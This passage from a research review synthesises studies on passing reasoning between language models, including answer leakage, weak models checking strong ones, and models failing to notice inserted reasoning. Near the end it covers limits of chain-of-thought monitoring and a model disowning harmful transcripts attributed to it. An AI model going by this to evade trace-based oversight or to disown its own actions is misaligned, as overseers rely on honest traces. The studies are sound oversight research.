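| Sender: Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 84.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| Sender: GPT-OSS-20B | 76.7 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Sender: Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Receiver: Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| Receiver: SmolLM3-3B | 40.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Receiver: DeepSeek's 8B Llama model | 36.7 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Receiver: Qwen3-0.6B | 15.6 | 40.7 | 8.1 |

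The team divided each trace into ten parts of roughly equal length and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, up to the whole trace. In one mode, the software closed the reasoning and the receiver had to answer at once, while in the other it could continue reasoning first. The receiver made five attempts with each prefix, and a majority vote decided its answer.

With the complete trace, the receivers came within half a point of the sender's accuracy on AIME and MMLU-Pro, on average, and within 3.6 points on ZebraLogic. This is weak evidence that they can use the reasoning, because a complete trace usually contains the answer. The results from shorter prefixes are more informative.

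### Do receivers succeed before the answer appears?

Cheng and colleagues recorded where the correct answer first appeared in each trace, which they call answer leakage, and where each receiver first answered correctly. The next table shows the percentage of first correct answers that came before leakage. They give no figure for MMLU-Pro when receivers could continue.

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
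|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver answers at once | 5.5 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Receiver continues reasoning | 88.1 | – | 77.1 |

On AIME, when receivers had to answer immediately, the contents of the trace mattered far more than which model read it. The receivers mostly copied the answer, and in 94.5% of cases their first success came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, all four receivers also improved at almost the same rate, although Qwen3-1.7B alone solves three times as many of these problems as Qwen3-0.6B.

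On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the receivers differed before they were given any of the trace. Their ranking stayed much the same until they had nearly all of it. Many of the questions they got right early on were probably ones they could have answered without the trace.

On ZebraLogic, a receiver can also use a partial answer. When receivers had to answer immediately, they first succeeded after the trace had stated, on average, 82.8% of the answer's details. When they could continue reasoning, they needed only 37.7%, so they must have worked out much of the solution themselves.

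The AIME figures have a small bias because the software counts an answer as leaked when the right number appears anywhere in the trace, even as an unrelated intermediate result. Some answers therefore seem to appear earlier than they do, so the 94.5% may be slightly too high and the 88.1% slightly too low.

### How many of the early successes are due to the trace?

The 88.1% includes problems that the receivers could have solved alone. To exclude these, Cheng and colleagues looked at AIME problems that the receiver failed alone but solved when given a prefix that didn't yet contain the answer. They classified 494 such prefixes. The 12 pairs of models and 90 problems make 1,080 combinations, and judging by their solo scores, the receivers fail about 700 of them alone. So in roughly 70% of those failures, the receiver succeeded when given some prefix without the answer.

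Some of this apparent help is luck, because a receiver gets a new chance with every prefix. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and gains nothing from the trace. If its wrong answers all differ, the correct answer wins a vote among five attempts 26% of the time, and wins at least once across six prefixes 84% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the 494 cases how often the trace made the difference. The general rise in accuracy as the prefixes grew is better evidence that the trace helped, since luck alone would leave accuracy flat.

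A language model sorted the 494 prefixes by the kind of help they offered. In 235 of them, the sender had mainly found an approach. For example, one prefix explained how to work out which positions lose in a game where two players take turns removing one or four tokens. In another 234, the sender had made concrete progress, such as reducing a long condition on three numbers that add up to 300 to the equation 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is approximate. Still, it suggests that a receiver can benefit from either kind of help. Tandem's guidance offers both, since it includes a plan and the main calculation steps.

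### Can agreement between receivers tell the sender when to stop?

The sender could stop writing once a prefix contains enough for the receivers to answer. Cheng and colleagues simulated a rule that stops the sender when all receivers give the same answer, and a stricter one that requires this agreement at two prefixes in a row. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the sender, in percentage points, for all four receivers. The share of the trace written before stopping is in brackets.

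| | Receivers answer at once | Receivers continue reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one agreement | −11.9 (68%) | −3.3 (60%) |
| AIME, two in a row | +1.5 (82%) | −0.7 (74%) |
| MMLU-Pro, one agreement | −7.5 (52%) | −2.0 (53%) |
| MMLU-Pro, two in a row | −2.8 (67%) | −0.7 (56%) |
| ZebraLogic, one agreement | −3.8 (86%) | −0.2 (81%) |
| ZebraLogic, two in a row | −0.6 (94%) | +0.3 (89%) |

A single agreement often comes too early. When four receivers answered AIME problems at once, only 67% of first agreements came after the answer had appeared in the sender's reasoning, compared with 92% for two agreements in a row. Stopping after two agreements in a row therefore mostly cuts what the sender writes after finding the answer, such as checks of its work.

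The savings don't include the receivers' work. If the receivers continue the reasoning, four of them with five attempts each write 20 continuations for every prefix. On AIME, the stricter rule would need about 150 continuations to save a quarter of one trace by a fairly small model. Receivers that answer immediately write very little, so using them that way could save money if the sender is much larger than they are.

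### Does it help if both models come from the same family?

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model start a solution and another finish it. The starting models were Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 68.1% and 60.8% on the MATH test when working alone. Smaller models from the same two families finished the solutions.

They added up the log-probabilities of the sender's tokens and cut the solution where the sum reached 25%, 50% or 75% of the total. An unlikely token adds more to this sum than a likely one, so the cuts divide the solution by the sender's uncertainty rather than by length. The table shows the percentage of finished solutions that were correct.

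| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, then Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 4B, then Llama 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 70B, then Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, then Llama 8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that handoffs work better between models of the same family, but their results support this only in part. The Llama receiver continued Gemma 4B's reasoning better than the Gemma receiver did, wherever the reasoning was cut off. Both receivers also did better with Gemma 4B's text than with Llama 70B's, probably because Gemma 4B was better at solving these problems.

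We can estimate the effect of model family by comparing how much each receiver gained from Gemma's text instead of Llama's. At the first two cuts, Gemma 1B gained about 4 points more than Llama 8B, which may be a family effect. At the last cut, Gemma 1B had no such advantage.

A short start could also lower scores. Llama 8B scored 4 to 6 points lower when given the first quarter of a solution than when working alone, even when the text came from a model in its own family. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it put the unfinished solution after the question in the user's message instead of in the receiver's own answer. The team didn't check whether the longer starts already contained the answer, so some of the gains from giving 75% of a solution may come from copying.

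### Do stronger models write more useful traces?

A strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with 12 senders and two small receivers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, on MATH, GPQA and questions from the law school admission test. The researchers cut correct traces after every third sentence and had the receivers continue each prefix for up to 1,024 tokens. A sender's score is the receivers' average accuracy over all prefixes, from the first few sentences to the full trace.

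The receivers solved only 20–27% of the problems alone, about the rate for guessing on the two multiple-choice tests, so they could rarely have found the answer without the sender's reasoning. The next table gives results for half of the senders. The first column shows the sender's average accuracy on the three tests, and the others show the receivers' accuracy on MATH.

| Sender | Sender alone | All prefixes | Prefixes without the answer |
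|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 34.7 | 29.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 39.1 | 37.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models whose reasoning was passed to others, but its reasoning ranked 11th in usefulness to them. Kimi-K2 ranked first overall, but only because the answer often appears in its traces before they end. When prefixes containing the answer are excluded, Kimi-K2 falls from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, and OpenReasoning-32B ranks first on all three tests. The other rankings change less because the answer appears late in most traces, typically 87–89% of the way through.

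Across all senders and tests, the correlation between a sender's accuracy and its usefulness was −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that current training makes strong models harder for weak ones to follow. But they limited each sender to 8,192 tokens, which penalizes models that reason at length. QwQ-32B scored only 51% under this limit, slightly below Gemma-3-27B, but solved 97.9% of MATH-500 in Li and Goyal's tests with 32,000 tokens. Longer traces also tended to be more useful, with a correlation of +0.68. So the accuracy scores partly measure how briefly a model writes, and brief traces help weak receivers less. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was still −0.37 after the team controlled for average length, but average length doesn't measure how often a sender hit the token limit.

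The choice of receiver made little difference to how the senders ranked. On 151 MATH problems, the ranking with Llama-3.3-70B, a far stronger receiver, was almost the same as with Phi-3-Mini. Model family had a small effect here too. When a 14B Qwen model was the receiver, senders built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on the law questions.

Usefulness also matters when a weak model has to check a strong one's work. On MATH problems that most senders got wrong, Phi-3-Mini recognized 81% of DeepSeek-R1's faulty traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. On GPQA it did little better than guessing, whichever model sent the trace, probably because it lacked the scientific knowledge to notice the errors.

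### Do receivers adopt wrong conclusions too?

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) had five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters exchange complete reasoning traces. One test, MedCalc-Bench, involves calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Another model removed any explicit statement of the answer from each trace, and the receiving model then had to answer without further reasoning.

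Sharing a trace raised how often two models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. Average accuracy rose much less, and only with traces from the three larger models. The models averaged 29% without any reasoning, 37–39% with the larger models' traces, and 23–24% with traces from the two smaller models. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the questions without reasoning, but only 24% after reading a 1.5B model's trace. The 1.5B model improved from 14% with its own reasoning to 34% with QwQ-32B's.

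The receivers therefore followed the sender's reasoning even when it was worse than their own. They couldn't correct it, so the result may be weak evidence about receivers that can continue the reasoning. Removing the stated answer also doesn't rule out copying, since a formula with the patient's numbers filled in leaves the receiver only some arithmetic to do.

Training a sender can make its reasoning more persuasive without making it more useful. After a 1.5B DeepSeek model was trained with reinforcement learning on these medical questions, its traces led the five receivers to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but the receivers' accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a 3B Llama model as the sender, both agreement and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points.

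Pal and colleagues also had several models write one trace together. Two models proposed the next few words, and a third added the proposal it scored as more predictable. This method gave the highest agreement between receivers, but their average accuracy was only 38–40%, about the same as with the best single sender.

### Why are the guidability scores so much lower?

Li and Goyal's receiving models rarely solved hard problems, even when a stronger model had started the reasoning. This seems to conflict with the frequent early successes on AIME in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The choice of receiving models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 8B Llama model. In Li and Goyal's study, these two models' guidability on their individual sets was only 29.9% and 35.0%, respectively.

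The questions differ much more. Li and Goyal kept only problems that a receiver solved at most once in eight attempts. Cheng and colleagues used all 90 AIME problems, of which their receivers solved about a third on their own. Their 88.1% figure covers only problems that the sender solved, and two of the three senders have 4 billion parameters. The larger guides in the guidability test can probably solve harder problems.

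The scoring widens the gap further. Guidability is the average success rate over four prefix lengths, while a first success needs only one success among up to ten prefixes. The earlier receiver, which has a 20% chance on every attempt and gains nothing from the trace, would succeed at least once in six prefixes 84% of the time, but its guidability would be 20%. It could easily end up in the guidability test, since about half the time it solves a problem at most once in eight attempts.

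Question selection and scoring could therefore account for most of the difference. We can't tell how much each contributes, because neither study scored the same problems both ways. In both studies, receivers solve more problems as the prefix grows, but the reasons may differ. In the guidability test, most of the improvement may come from prefixes that already contain the answer, whereas many of the AIME successes came before the answer appeared in the prefix.

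Difficulty probably explains this too, as in the training experiments in the previous section. The sender may need to write only a short start if the receiver sometimes solves such problems alone, but most of the solution if the receiver almost never does.

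## Does a model notice that part of its reasoning is not its own?

If a large model's input showed that a much weaker model had written the equations for Aya's walk, the large model would have good reason to check them before going on. The input usually doesn't include this information, and it didn't in the full-record handoffs that Ganz and colleagues tested. The receiving model can still recover from an error by checking the mathematics, but it can't give a strong model's steps more weight than a weak one's unless it can identify which model wrote them.

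Not noticing can also be useful. Most of the schemes in this report depend on the receiving model continuing from the steps it is given, and rechecking every step might use up the computation that the handoff saved.

### Can models detect changes to their reasoning?

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a 200-question sample of MMLU-Pro. The researchers changed half of the reasoning traces and left the rest alone, so guessing would score 50%.

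In one setup, the model received a complete trace and judged whether anyone had changed it. In the other, it received the first half of a trace, finished the reasoning and had to point out any changes along the way. In a separate test, the model was told what kind of change to look for and had to locate it.

| Change | Detecting it, after a warning | Locating it (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence inserted | Usually the easiest to detect | 42.5–89.5% |
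| One step removed | – | Below 10% |
| One step paraphrased | – | Below 10% |
| Second half deleted | Mostly near chance on GPQA and MMLU-Pro | – |
| First half paraphrased | Near chance, sometimes below | – |
| Another model's reasoning substituted | Near chance or modestly above, sometimes below | – |

Without a warning, the models never commented on the changes, even when half the trace was missing or another model had written all of it. With a warning, they did only modestly better than chance, and often the difference could have been luck. To be reliably above chance, a model needs to score about 57% on 200 questions, or about 68% on the 30 AIME problems.

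In the test closest to a real handoff, Napa and colleagues replaced the first half of the trace with another model's reasoning on the same problem. Scores were often no better than 50%. In the two successes they print for replaced traces, Qwen detected a mismatch between the answer letters in the trace and the question, rather than recognizing another model's style.

The inserted sentence was also unusually easy to spot, because it was about the Amazon rainforest. When the team instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below the 50% that a model would score by always answering "no". A program extracted the verdicts from a fixed format, so missing verdicts may have lowered the scores.

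Napa and colleagues also describe an informal 2025 forum report by Cywiński and colleagues, which tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500. Those models rarely flagged changes to their reasoning either, though they were more likely to notice changes that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

### Do models recognize their own writing?

If a model could recognize its own style of reasoning, it should detect changes to its own traces more easily than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the four models on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that models detect changes by spotting abnormal reasoning, without any special knowledge of their own style. This is plausible, but the models had to judge whether someone had changed a trace, not who had written it. A model might recognize its own traces and still be poor at finding changes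 in them.

They contrast this result with earlier evidence that models can recognize their own final answers, but that evidence is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one team that found some of this ability, which became very strong after fine-tuning, and another that found models just picked whichever answer seemed best when trying to identify their own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) also found no stable recognition in several leading models of the time.

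### Are the leading closed models better at this?

Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models because their developers don't let users insert text into the hidden reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted visible text instead, including imitations of reasoning. They asked each model about harmless preferences, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice and asked the model whether it had written that text.

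When answering immediately, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own. When it could reason first, its accuracy on inserted reasoning reached 96%, averaged over changed and unchanged texts. Four of the eight models in this test almost never detected inserted text.

Noticing inserted text and resisting it were partly separate. When another model reworded the inserted text, the Claude models became much more likely to say it was not theirs, but hardly more likely to return to their usual choice. Whether they returned depended mainly on whether the text argued against that choice. A model given another model's reasoning could therefore notice the unfamiliar style and still follow the argument, although these results concern preferences about games and may not apply to mathematics.

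The results on recorded coding work were less consistent. Opus 4.5 could often tell its own SWE-bench transcripts from those of other models, but Opus 4.6 labeled nearly every transcript as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 was more likely to label a transcript as its own if the task had succeeded. Some models also relied on accidental clues, such as hidden formatting tags left by the testing software. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which one turn had been replaced. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did.

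A later study found that open models also rarely say that their text has been altered. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while 19 models were writing short factual answers. The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been swapped in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall. They usually explained the odd word as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

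After each swap, all 19 models gave lower probabilities to the words they wrote next. A system might therefore detect inserted text from token probabilities even when the model doesn't mention it. But nonsense words make any text harder to continue, and a fluent step by another model might not lower the probabilities.

### Does it help to label who wrote what?

Models are poor at working out who wrote a passage, so a system could label who wrote it. Such labels barely helped Opus in the coding experiments. Two other studies tested labels more directly, with conflicting results.

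*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debates in which copies of a model answer a question, read another copy's answer and then answer again. Normally the prompt labels one answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's. On medical questions where the two answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without the labels, it chose the peer's answer 51% of the time and its own 49%.

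The labels made models favour the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Removing them helped on balance. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 64%, while the rate of useful corrections fell by only 15%.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested models that answered questions using supplied evidence and a message containing another model's answer. The models gave up right answers about equally often, with no significant difference, whether the prompt described the message as a teammate's, as unverified tool output or not at all. Even telling the models to prioritize the evidence didn't help. The result is firmest for two models on one test, since several other comparisons were too small to rule out a modest effect.

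The two findings may be compatible. In the debates, the labels showed a model which answer was its own. In the later study, every message came from elsewhere, and the labels changed only how its source was described. A model may respond to whether an answer is its own but be little affected by how reliable the other source is said to be. If so, labelling a small model's steps could backfire by making the large model defer to them more.

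Both studies labelled only whole answers or messages, and neither told the receiver how strong the sender was. They therefore don't show whether labelling individual steps within a trace, or stating the sender's strength, would help a receiver give less weight to a weak sender.

### How do mistakes pass from one model to another?

Gong and colleagues compared each receiver's answers with and without the message, keeping the evidence the same. Across five receivers and five tests, the receiver could solve 2,667 cases alone. Adding the message led to a wrong answer in 297 of them (11%), and the highest rate for any combination of receiver and test was 32%. In 77 of the 82 failures the team checked, the receiver had given the sender's specific wrong answer.

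The sender's conclusion had a clear effect of its own. Reversing it while keeping the evidence citations and the format of the reasoning moved accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested. Letting the receiver answer before it read the message didn't prevent the errors. Pointing out exactly where the sender had gone wrong was the strongest protection, and general warnings helped less.

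Discarding every message from an unreliable sender would also lose useful work. On one test, Kimi K2.6 answered 87 questions incorrectly. Its messages lowered the receiver's score by 23 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

Removing messages therefore raises accuracy only if a system can identify the wrong ones accurately enough. On a database test where the sender was wrong 61% of the time, at least 66% of the removed messages would have to be wrong for removal to help. On a test where the sender was wrong 13% of the time, at least 94% would have to be wrong.

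Reasoning can also mislead models that only judge an answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), every judge accepted more answers after reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning for those answers. The paper suggests that this reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong. Some strong judges used reasoning to find errors they had missed without it, so hiding it from them isn't clearly better.

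Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on whether models notice unsafe reasoning that is not their own. They gave models transcripts in which earlier turns, presented as the model's own, described seriously harmful actions. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The test included no harmful transcripts that Opus had written, so the model may disown any bad behaviour, including its own. A model that disowns an action may also still continue it.

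### What can a reader conclude from a mixed-origin trace?

People read reasoning traces partly to find out why a model gave an answer and whether it was planning something harmful. For a trace with more than one author, they also need to know who wrote each part. The text may not show this, and the models' remarks can be misleading. After Cetoli inserted the word "rowboat" into an answer by Qwen2.5-72B, the model generated an apology and a claim that it had meant to write something else, so a reader would have taken the word for the model's own mistake.

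The software that manages the handoffs doesn't have this problem because it can identify which model produced each token. It could store that information alongside the trace with almost no overhead. For systems like SpecReason, the record should also include the small model's rejected drafts, which the finished trace omits.

Even with a complete record, the trace may not show what determined the answer. Gong and colleagues had people examine 60 traces in which a receiver abandoned a correct answer. The receivers had nearly always cited the relevant evidence but followed the sender anyway. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, usually with very similar reasoning. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

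More careful reading may not be enough. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine trace-analysis tasks on which human reviewers and leading models often did no better than chance. The cases were chosen because the trace leaves out or misrepresents the cause of a behaviour, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary traces.

Rerunning the receiver gives more direct evidence. To test whether the answer 204 depended on the large model's equations, we could remove them and let the small model continue several times from the same point. The answer depended on the equations if the small model now usually gives 1,055, but not if it still usually gives 204. The same test can show whether a harmful conclusion depended on the sender's text, but it takes several extra runs per passage, so it suits audits better than routine use.
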